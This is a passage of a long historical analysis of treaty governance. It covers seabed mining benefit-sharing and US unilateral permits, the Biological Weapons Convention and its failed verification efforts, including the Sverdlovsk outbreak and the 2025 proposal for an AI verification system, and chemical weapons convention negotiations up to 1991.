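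Deciding how much miners should pay is another difficulty. The Authority again turned to MIT, whose Materials Systems Laboratory compares ways of charging them in *Development of an Economic Model* (2022). One draft would take 2 per cent of the gross value of the metals, rising to 6 per cent. The International Seabed Authority (2022) calculates that these rates equal about 4.8 and 14.2 per cent of the price of the raw nodules, which is lower because much of the metals' value comes from processing on land. It puts a government's total take from a mine on land, including income tax, at 35 to 55 per cent, though a seabed miner may also owe tax to its own government.

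Seabed mining may produce little money to share. The environmental group Oceans North told the Council that one economic study estimated mines on land would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would earn that year. Bombaka and Tippet (2026), in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a briefing on Greenpeace's website, also doubt that the proposals would bring developing countries material benefits. Oceans North and Greenpeace both oppose seabed mining, but some delegates raised the same concern in July 2026. The Council still had not agreed on a formula for sharing the proceeds. It also failed again to agree on how to elect the commission that is supposed to help countries whose mines lose business, and the Enterprise still had only an interim head.

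### The American route, 2025 and 2026

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with exploration contracts from the Authority, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. Both explore sites that earlier applicants had handed over for the benefit of developing countries. In March 2025 the company's American subsidiary announced that it would apply to mine in international waters under the 1980 American law. On 24 April President Trump directed federal agencies by executive order to speed up permits for such mining.

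Groves (2012) had already argued in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* that a country that never accepted the Authority does not legally need its permission. But Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, said that unilateral mining would violate international law, and members reaffirmed in 2026 that the Authority alone controls mining in the Area.

They have found it harder to act on that view. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors to ask about possible breaches of their obligations. None reported a breach, and two called the inquiry unlawful. In May the two Metals Company subsidiaries asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law of the sea tribunal, to suspend the inquiry. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases brought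 before the Chamber. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to give the companies more information about the inquiry and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. During the same session the Council extended the Nauru-sponsored company's exploration contract, though several members said this did not prejudge the inquiry. The Assembly could not agree to ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention.

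Applications made outside the Authority's system overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved sites, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The United States told the July meeting that it had received applications but approved none. Its ocean agency, NOAA, has since moved closer to approval. In August it published The Metals Company's combined application for exploration and mining, according to the company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). Two conservation groups sued on 30 September over NOAA's certification of an exploration application, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency withheld documents the public had a right to see. The Metals Company said in November that it expected a decision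 by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had not announced a decision by early December.

The United States awarded seabed mining leases in November, but in its own waters, where the Authority has no role. A company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre, according to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026). The same month, a federal court found that the government had broken endangered species law in preparing another sale, off Guam and the Mariana Islands, according to *Court* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026).

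### Sharing gains of unknown size

States agreed on a principle while the size of the gains was still uncertain. No country voted against the common heritage declaration in 1970, perhaps partly because few could tell how much they would have to give up. The conflict grew when delegates negotiated detailed terms for applying the principle, assuming that mining would soon be a large business. Developing countries insisted on an Enterprise, and the United States refused a treaty it otherwise wanted, partly over charges on mining companies. The Enterprise has never mined anything, and no company has ever paid those charges.

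Better forecasts might not have persuaded the United States to join the treaty. Reagan's objections to the voting rules and to the precedent did not depend on how much the nodules were worth, and the country stayed out even after the revision.

The method for dividing sites doesn't depend on a forecast of metal prices, and it outlasted the treaty's nickel ceiling and payment rates, which negotiators discarded before anyone had used them. But in 1994 governments also put off setting the royalty rates and the sharing formula, which they could easily do because nobody was about to mine. They now have to settle both, and the delay has made this harder because one company is ready to start and can turn to another government.

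The High Seas Treaty, in force since January 2026, takes a different approach to genetic material from marine life, which may lead to medicines and other products of unknown value. The treaty (United Nations, 2025) requires researchers to report what they collect and make samples and data available to others. Developed countries also pay into a fund every year, whether or not anyone has sold a product. Each pays an amount equal to half its contribution to the agreement's budget, so a country that contributes $200,000 pays another $100,000. The parties can later replace this with another system, such as payments linked to sales.

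Developing countries therefore receive something before there are any profits, and nobody has to agree on a forecast. But the sums are small and do not depend on what the discoveries turn out to be worth. The text also leaves unresolved who owns the material, since it lists both the common heritage principle and the freedom of the high seas among its principles. The parties hold their first conference in early 2027 and have not yet decided whether companies will pay a share of their sales.

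## Biological weapons, 1925 to 1992: a ban without inspection

Gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, including over 100,000 deaths, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the later treaty on biological weapons. In the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925, governments promised not to use gas in war again, and extended the promise to germ weapons, which had played almost no part in the fighting. The protocol banned only use, so a state could still develop, manufacture and stockpile these weapons.

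Reservations weakened the protocol further. Hansard (1968) records a British defence minister telling Parliament that Britain, the Soviet Union and others had reserved the right to use such weapons in retaliation. For those states the protocol was only a promise not to use the weapons first, and a state that wants to be able to retaliate needs a stockpile. Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it, and used germ weapons in China during the Second World War. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

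### Britain separates germs from gas

After 1945 diplomats usually discussed biological and chemical weapons together, often within plans for general disarmament that produced no agreement. Britain proposed to deal with them separately. Its disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, submitted a working paper on microbiological warfare in Geneva on 6 August 1968 (CBW Events, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*). In July 1969 he followed it with a draft treaty and a draft Security Council resolution, as he told Parliament (Hansard, 1969).

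Supporters of separate bans on chemical and biological weapons, later including the United States, argued that armies had fought with chemical weapons and many still kept them to deter attack. Those armies would not give them up without reliable assurance that their rivals had done the same, and nobody had yet found a way to provide it. Fewer governments depended on biological weapons, so a ban on those did not have to wait.

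In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies responded with a draft that covered both chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet delegate said that the Geneva Protocol had always treated the two together, and that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The objection had some merit. The British draft offered only a pledge to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and governments are under less pressure to finish solving a problem once they have settled the easier half. The chemical treaty did take until 1993.

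### Nixon's decision

In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, asked for a review of the country's chemical and biological programmes because he expected criticism of them to grow. According to Wampler's (2001) guide to the declassified papers, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, the Vietnam War was adding to that criticism. President Nixon's science advisers recommended that the United States give up offensive biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent similar arguments to his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser.

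In October, National Security Council staff summarised the review for senior officials. The table shows the staff's view of lethal weapons of each kind and what Nixon then decided.

| | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Long delay before any effect | Very rapid |
| Military use | None clearly defined | Reply in kind to a chemical attack |
| Alongside nuclear weapons | Probably redundant | Possible middle option in Europe, though doubtful |
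| Soviet threat | Little evidence | Soviet forces in Europe ahead of American ones |
| Decision | Renounce and destroy | No first use, but keep a stockpile |

The staff also thought that germ weapons were hard to control, that their effects were hard to predict, and that retaliation in kind would come too late to achieve anything. Weapons meant to sicken people without killing them seemed useful only for striking first at a poorly defended "third world" enemy that could not escalate. Every agency, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed keeping a full biological capability.

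The staff described biological weapons as relatively inexpensive and thought virtually any industrial nation could make them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer states could copy. *A Farewell to Germs*, Jonathan Tucker's study of the administration's decision, counts the fear of such copying among the motives.

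Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined the biological programme to defence, but allowed the research into offensive aspects needed to work out what defences were required. It also barred officials from using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare". In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living things produce.

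Politics at home also mattered. The next day, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved this. The decision also did not limit the American war effort in Vietnam, because it left forces there free to use tear gas and herbicides, the chemicals that had drawn much of the protest.

### A weapon of little use?

Many writers conclude that states banned biological weapons because they did not want them. The American review is good evidence for this, because the same officials considered biological and chemical weapons in the same weeks. They gave up biological weapons, which they thought nearly useless, and kept chemical weapons, which they thought they might need. Canada, Sweden and Britain then declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. In terms of the earlier payoff table, states now gained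 more from restraint than they lost, as they had with CFC spray cans.

But Nixon ended the American programme just as 25 years of effort had paid off, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, which describes a stockpile of seven agents and toxins, with munitions filled and in refrigerated storage. The weapon looked useless to a country that could already destroy its enemies in other ways. A state without nuclear weapons might have judged differently, and the Soviet Union did, even though it had thousands of them.

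### The 1972 treaty

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a new draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. In a memorandum the same day, Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff told Kissinger that it looked very similar to the British draft. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, called the change sudden, after two years of Soviet criticism. It is still unclear why Moscow changed its mind.

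The two superpowers submitted identical texts that August, and in December the UN General Assembly commended the treaty by 110 votes to none. France abstained because it found the international controls inadequate and feared the treaty might weaken the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas. China took no part in the talks and later called the treaty a "sham". The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. The US Senate delayed its approval until December 1974 while senators argued over whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, and the convention entered into force on 26 March 1975.

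Article I forbids parties ever to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion, because the ban depends on what a party holds something for. A laboratory may keep a dangerous organism to make a vaccine, but a government that keeps the same organism to fill bombs breaks the treaty. Because Article I doesn't list specific organisms, it also covers those that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. But anyone checking compliance has to judge intentions as well as count containers. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread disease in war, with no exception for peaceful purposes.

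The article does not mention research, so a party that studies an agent for defence can learn a good deal about using it in an attack. It also does not mention use, which the drafters left to the Geneva Protocol.

Parties had nine months from entry into force to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful purposes. In January 1976 the heads of all American federal agencies certified to the president that their agencies were complying. No outsider checked, and there was reason to doubt the assurance because a Senate committee had found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins despite Nixon's order.

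Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities anywhere under its control. This requirement covers activities by companies, universities and private citizens, whom the treaty does not bind directly, but each government decides what laws to pass.

A party that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence", though the treaty provides no means of collecting any. The Council may then investigate, and parties must cooperate. But the treaty's three depositary governments, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, are permanent members of the Council and can veto its decisions. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain in some votes, but members have rarely applied that rule. The Council was therefore unlikely to investigate any of the states most able to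 build a large biological arsenal.

### Why nobody could inspect

Britain had said in 1968 that verification was not technically possible. Unlike a nuclear programme, a biological weapons programme does not need a rare raw material, and much of its research looks like ordinary medical research. Soviet governments had also long resisted foreign inspectors on their territory, so a demand for inspection would probably have ended the talks.

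The Americans could accept this because they thought a country that cheated would gain little. They had already decided to disarm whatever other countries did, and they relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The October summary had called the biological threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". For chemical weapons, by contrast, the United States said many states would want reliable assurance before they disarmed.

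The ban therefore relied on the belief that biological weapons were useless, instead of on verification. That works only if every party shares the belief. A government that values the weapons more can keep them with little risk of discovery, and may gain an advantage because the others have given theirs up.

### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons work in the early 1970s, at about the time they signed the treaty. They placed much of it in Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole programme was probably the largest biological weapons programme any country has run. Estimates put its workforce at tens of thousands of people across dozens of sites, but Russia has never published a full account to check them against. Western governments learned most of what they know from two defectors: Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat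 institute director who left in 1989, and Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who left in 1992.

Wampler suggests that the Soviets never believed the United States had stopped. A retired American general had claimed publicly in 1964 that germ weapons could halt a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and Nixon's order still allowed some research into offensive uses. Wampler also thinks the revelations about the CIA's stock were probably a motive, but they cannot have started the expansion, which began before the Senate committee published them in 1975. Without inspection, neither side could have proved that it was complying.

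### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the United States never took the matter to the Security Council.

Matthew Meselson, who had advised Kissinger in 1969, spent years asking for permission to investigate. When Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, he and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence. They reached the city in June 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports their findings.

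The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, notes from 42 autopsies, the names on gravestones, and interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead. The team identified 77 patients from these sources.

The researchers then worked out where people had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place, 57 had been in a strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from a military microbiology site called Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere in the city had attended army reserve classes at the neighbouring base. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home each evening. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along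 the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound.

Airport weather records showed that, between the start of the classes and the first human illness, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April. Such winds accounted for fewer than 2 per cent of the reports for the rest of the month. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they ate it, so it could hardly have produced a narrow line of cases downwind of a laboratory. Russian pathologists had also found that the dead had inhaled the disease. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on Monday 2 April.

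The team could not establish what the laboratory had been doing or why the release happened. The 2026 review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the usual explanation, that somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. Officials at the site said they had been developing a vaccine, which the treaty permits. The team traced the release to one compound on one day but could not prove a breach of Article I, because a breach depended on what the anthrax was for.

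Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, when the anthrax outbreak occurred there. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him, by then president, as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". The head of Yeltsin's disarmament committee soon expressed doubt that the laboratory was to blame. But in a declaration to the other parties that year, Russia acknowledged that offensive biological work had continued until March 1992.

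### Did the treaty fail?

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop, or even detect, its largest violation. One of the three governments entrusted with the treaty broke it for 17 years after it entered into force. Wasil and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of verification and too much reliance on states' reports about themselves.

Those who defend the treaty point to its effect on other countries. *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 parties and credits the treaty with a strong norm against biological weapons. France passed its own law against them in 1972, and both France and China joined the treaty in 1984 despite their earlier objections. No government now claims a right to possess these weapons. However, high membership is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because a country gives up little by joining a ban on a weapon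 it doesn't want, especially when there are no inspections.

Soviet conduct is better evidence of a norm. The Soviet government paraded its nuclear missiles through Moscow but hid its germ weapons programme behind a civilian organisation, and for more than ten years its officials defended a false story about contaminated meat. They would hardly have done so if they had expected other countries not to care. The norm led Soviet leaders to conceal the programme, but not to give it up.

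The treaty did not cause American disarmament, which Nixon had ordered before the superpowers agreed on a text, but it made that decision harder to reverse. A later president who wanted biological weapons again would have had to give three months' notice of withdrawal and explain publicly what "extraordinary events" had made it necessary. Soviet cheating also did less harm to the countries that complied than it would have if the banned weapon had been more useful, since the 1969 review had found no value in being able to retaliate in kind. The Soviet weapons were still dangerous, and in September 1991, two years after Pasechnik's defection, the parties asked a group of experts whether verification might be possible.

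## Biological weapons since 1991: the failed attempts to add verification

In September 1991, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention appointed a group of experts that became known as VEREX, short for verification experts. The group had to judge, on scientific and technical grounds alone, whether it was possible to verify compliance.

### Why biological weapons are hard to find

A state can grow a biological arsenal from a single vial. Bacteria that double every hour multiply about a thousandfold in ten hours and a millionfold in twenty, given enough food and room. A government can therefore keep a small frozen stock in an ordinary laboratory and grow the rest shortly before an attack, so inspectors who find no stockpile learn little about whether it has a weapons program.

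Inspecting the equipment also reveals little. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible because the technology is dual-use. According to *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), restrictions were considered even for breweries during earlier efforts at control, because they also use fermenters. Evidence can disappear quickly. Drug companies routinely sterilise their tanks with steam between batches, and the same procedure would kill a weapons culture long before inspectors arrived from abroad, though it might leave traces.

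Inspectors have still had some success. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations teams searched Iraq with far wider powers than any treaty was likely to give them. They found that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, used to feed bacterial cultures, much more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. But getting that admission took the inspectors four years, and Iraq admitted to filling weapons with the agents only after a senior official defected that August.

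### The 21 measures

VEREX met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993. Its *Report* (1993) identifies 21 possible measures. Governments could carry out some from a distance, such as studying satellite images, scientific publications and other states' declarations. Others would require visiting the site to interview staff, audit records, take samples or install monitoring instruments. The experts judged each measure by six criteria, including whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work and how it would affect commercial secrets.

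They concluded that every measure had uses and limitations, and that none could settle on its own whether a state was complying. Combinations of measures, on site and from a distance, could provide more useful information.

For example, suppose the world has 1,000 plants with large fermenters, and two of them secretly make weapons. A check detects a weapons plant nine times in ten, but also wrongly flags one honest plant in twenty. If inspectors used it on every plant, it would flag about 50 honest plants and one or both of the guilty ones. If they then pursued only the plants that also failed a second, unrelated check that is equally accurate, they would be left with two or three honest plants and, on average, 1.6 guilty ones.

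This works only if the checks are independent, but a government with a good cover story for its fermenters probably has one for its purchases of growth medium too. VEREX examined only some illustrative combinations and did not design a complete system.

### The draft protocol

In 1994 a special conference of the parties created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty. Dando and Whitby (2025) reprint its mandate, which mentions "possible verification measures" and calls for measures that are reliable but as unintrusive as possible, two aims that are in tension.

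Talks began in 1995. In the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text that had four main parts:

- Governments would declare their programmes of defence against biological weapons, their high-security laboratories, and certain vaccine plants and other production sites.
- Inspectors would visit some declared sites, choosing them at random, and could make further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration.
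- A party that suspected a breach could request an investigation of a particular site, or of an outbreak that looked like the result of an attack or an accident.
- A new international organisation would employ the inspectors, and a council of member states would decide on requests for investigations.

The visits were mainly meant to keep states honest in their declarations. A state that wanted to use a declared vaccine plant for weapons would have to expect outside inspectors there. Investigations were meant for actual accusations. With such rules in 1979, the parties might have been able to investigate the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak within weeks, instead of waiting thirteen years for permission.

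### The American rejection

President Clinton had called for a new international inspection system for biological weapons in 1998. The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, reviewed the draft protocol and turned against it. On 25 July, two days into what should have been the final round of talks, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text. It would "not improve our ability to verify compliance", according to *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, also reports a fear that the protocol would weaken the export controls that Western countries coordinate. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, calls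 this a "double rejection" because the United States refused both the draft and any further negotiation of an agreement of this kind.

The same visits can be too weak to catch a cheat and too intrusive for an honest company, because a cheat can work at an undeclared site or clean a declared one before the visit, while an honest plant shows inspectors its real processes. The United States also had the largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefence programme, so it would have had a lot to declare.

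The American drug industry made much the same case. Its trade association, PhRMA, supported the treaty's aims and would accept investigations of specific accusations, but opposed routine visits to companies that nobody suspected. In biotechnology, the organism that makes a drug can be the trade secret, and a visitor could carry some of it away on a swab. Companies also worried that the public might take any visit by weapons inspectors as a sign of guilt.

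The United States also had real defence secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and had assembled a small germ factory from equipment on the open market to see whether anyone would notice. Officials called the projects defensive. Declaring them would have revealed American worries to enemies, but secrecy gave other governments a reason to suspect the United States of cheating. The factory, which made only harmless bacteria, also showed how easily another country could build one the same way.

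### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the protocol compared it with the existing treaty, which had no inspections. Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) describes a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection, where the former disarmament ambassador James Leonard accepted that the draft had clear imperfections but said completing it would make the United States safer. The British scholars Pearson, Dando and Sims were much harsher, calling the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments" in the subtitle of *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001).

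The Soviet case offers some support for the protocol, which would have opened sites like Biopreparat's supposedly civilian ones to visitors. When American and British experts toured several of those sites in January 1991, they left convinced that the programme was offensive, despite what their hosts told them. But they knew where to go and what to look for because Vladimir Pasechnik had defected. Inspectors making random visits without such information might have mistaken a site for a vaccine plant.

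Mahley was probably right that the protocol could not have verified compliance, if that means proving that a country had no weapons. It might still have made a large programme harder to hide and more likely to attract questions. The administration gave that smaller benefit much less weight than the risk to American secrets.

### Were other countries hiding behind Washington?

Many delegations said in July 2001 that they wanted to finish the protocol. On the day Mahley spoke, India's ambassador said he hoped to conclude it (*Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*, 2001). However, the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, reported that diplomats suspected some colleagues of endorsing the text to "score cheap points", since they expected the United States to reject it anyway.

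There were good reasons to doubt that every country would have signed the protocol. Iran and several other developing countries wanted it to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment, and exporting countries were unwilling to give them up. The talks could have broken down over this issue even if the United States had made no statement.

Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings for CBW Events, notes in *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) that a number of delegations wanted to continue without the United States, and could have done so if the group had not needed consensus. They could also have left the group and written a separate treaty, as supporters of a ban on landmines had done in 1997, but none did. Perhaps they thought a protocol without the United States was worth little, but their inaction also suggests that few governments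 wanted inspections badly enough to pay for them without it. In 2009 the Obama administration also declined to reopen the talks.

### Annual declarations and a small office

The parties still have the confidence-building measures they agreed on in 1986, which are annual declarations about laboratories, vaccine plants, biodefence work and unusual outbreaks. States face no penalty for ignoring them, and nobody is responsible for checking the declarations. By 1993, when the treaty had more than 130 parties, only 58 had ever taken part and only 12 had done so in all seven rounds, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Participation had risen to about half of the parties by the early 2020s. Membership has grown faster than openness. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* records that Comoros and Kiribati brought the number of parties to 190 in 2025.

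In 2006 the parties created an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva to collect the declarations and help run meetings, but the unit cannot carry out inspections. It began with three staff, and the parties added a fourth post in 2022. At the end of the 2010s the convention's entire budget, including its meetings, was about $1.4 million a year.

### The working group since 2022

The 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. It created a working group, which works by consensus, with 60 days of meetings over four years to discuss how to strengthen the treaty. The conference also proposed two new bodies, one to advise on science and the other to promote peaceful cooperation in biology.

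The parties had hoped to finish by the end of 2025. When the December session closed, delegates had just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed on about half the text. Guthrie complains that Iran kept reopening points on which no other delegation had supported it. Russia then blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which lasted one day instead of three.

In February 2026 the agreed share of the draft rose from about 60 to 75 per cent, but governments remained far apart on verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group to discuss verification, though delegates disagreed about what it should cover. The United States wanted to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Others wanted to cover the whole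 treaty, including Article X, under which parties promise to share biological knowledge and equipment for peaceful purposes. If Article X were included, a country that denied an export licence might have to defend its own compliance. Some delegations also insisted that only legally binding measures could count as verification, while others wanted to add voluntary ones.

At the start of the August session, delegations refused to confirm in the full meeting some paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks, and the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, adjourned early. He then moved most of the work into small groups, each with a diplomat to look for compromises. By the end of the week, delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

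Much of this progress came from reusing words that governments had already accepted. The group on verification borrowed language from Article I, and delegates agreed on a paragraph about trade restrictions by recalling earlier review conferences. Reusing language helps to finish a document but commits governments to little that is new. Every paragraph also remains provisional until governments accept the whole document, so the share agreed is a poor measure of how close they are to a deal. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists export controls among the issues still deeply contested after August. Delegates also disagreed about whether the new bodies should need consensus and about how much the annual meeting could decide.

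The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 with five days to resolve all this. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the treaty lacked a permanent body to assess new science, a mechanism for cooperation, and any way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The draft would create the first two and continue talks on verification.

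### Trump's AI proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats who had heard American objections to verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

The speech gave no details, and the White House published no plan. The United States submitted no paper to the December working group, but it held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their declarations, to flag worrying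 research and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. DiNanno mentioned verification only at the end, without linking it to AI.

Little seems to have happened since. Guthrie's reports on the February and August sessions describe American positions on the scope of verification, legally binding measures and funding, but no proposal for an AI system. When the August session opened, the only working paper was one from Iran about attacks on medical and biological sites.

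AI could still help with parts of the problem that VEREX studied. Software could compare declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images across thousands of sites, and perhaps reduce false alarms. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to. Governments would still have to decide what information to hand over, and whether anyone could visit a site that the software flagged.

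## Chemical weapons, 1968 to 1997: how intrusive inspection was agreed

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for international inspectors, which the biological treaty does not. They visit factories routinely and can go to any site in a party's territory if another party asks. The chemical treaty fills 103 pages in one standard reference work, compared with less than four for the biological treaty, according to Ian Kenyon in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*. Kenyon, a British diplomat, ran the office that prepared for the chemical treaty's entry into force, so he knew the text well and had reason to view it favorably.

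### Why the talks stalled

The disarmament conference in Geneva put chemical and biological weapons on its agenda in 1968. In 1972, after the biological treaty was finished, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a chemical treaty adapted from its text. It would have been another ban without inspectors, and Western governments refused. Both blocs had large stocks of gas and trained their troops to fight in it. Near the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union still had 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States had 29,000.

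Western governments wanted proof that chemical weapons stocks were gone, so they demanded on-site inspections, which the Soviet bloc rejected as a cover for spying. Neutral states suggested relying on declarations. Between 1972 and 1978, delegations submitted some 60 working papers without settling the question. In separate talks from 1976 to 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on many features of the later treaty, including controls on precursors (the chemicals from which weapons are made) and a ten-year period for destroying all stocks. They also agreed on inspections of suspect sites, but only if the suspected state consented.

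### Gas attacks and a Soviet reversal

In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General confirmed that mustard gas and nerve agents had been used in the war between Iraq and Iran. Kenyon thinks this gave the talks new urgency. In March 1988 the Iraqi government killed thousands of people in gas attacks on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and Kenyon thinks pictures from the town built public support for a ban. The war also showed that gas still worked against troops without good masks. By some estimates, up to twenty states outside the two blocs were seriously interested in acquiring it.

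In April 1984 George Bush, then the American vice-president, presented a draft treaty with challenge inspections, which one party could demand at short notice if it suspected another of cheating. The Soviet Union immediately dismissed the draft, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, but it still became the basis for the talks. The draft was lopsided because, apart from sites already open to routine inspection, challenge inspections covered only places that a government owned or controlled. These included every factory in the Soviet Union but few of the private chemical plants in the United States.

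On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that his country would accept challenge inspections with no right of refusal. Mikhail Gorbachev was by then seeking several arms agreements with the West, and the missile treaty he signed that December also provided for inspections.

Western governments could demand intrusive inspections at little risk as long as Moscow was certain to refuse. Once that was no longer certain, they had to consider foreign inspectors on their own bases. An American review warned that inspectors might learn military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The United States had just publicly revealed its stealth aircraft after developing it in secret for years.

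Negotiators settled on managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected state hide unrelated secrets as long as it tries to show in some other way that it is complying. Britain tested the idea in six practice inspections at highly sensitive sites and reported the results in 1990. Conference on Disarmament records show that the Soviet Union submitted a paper on a trial inspection at a military facility that same year, and that Spain reported on another in 1992. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed further protection for the inspected state. Some delegates saw this proposal as a retreat from inspections "anytime, anywhere", but it became the basis of the final text.

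### The last 500 tonnes

The two superpowers also began to disarm together. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, they agreed to exchange data on their stocks and to let each other check it. In June 1990 Bush, now president, and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. Within eight years of the worldwide treaty taking effect, they would cut their stocks further, to 500 tonnes. A special conference would then decide whether to destroy the rest.

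Five hundred tonnes was less than 2 per cent of either stockpile, but keeping it would have undermined the treaty, because the two largest possessors would have kept weapons for at least eight years while asking everyone else to give up theirs. France also wanted a "security stock" for retaliation, in case some countries with chemical weapons stayed out of the treaty.

In May 1991 the United States dropped its demand. President Bush renounced the use of chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", from the day the treaty took effect, and committed the country to destroying its whole stockpile (Bush 1991, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Delegates then agreed on a complete ban with the same rules for all countries.

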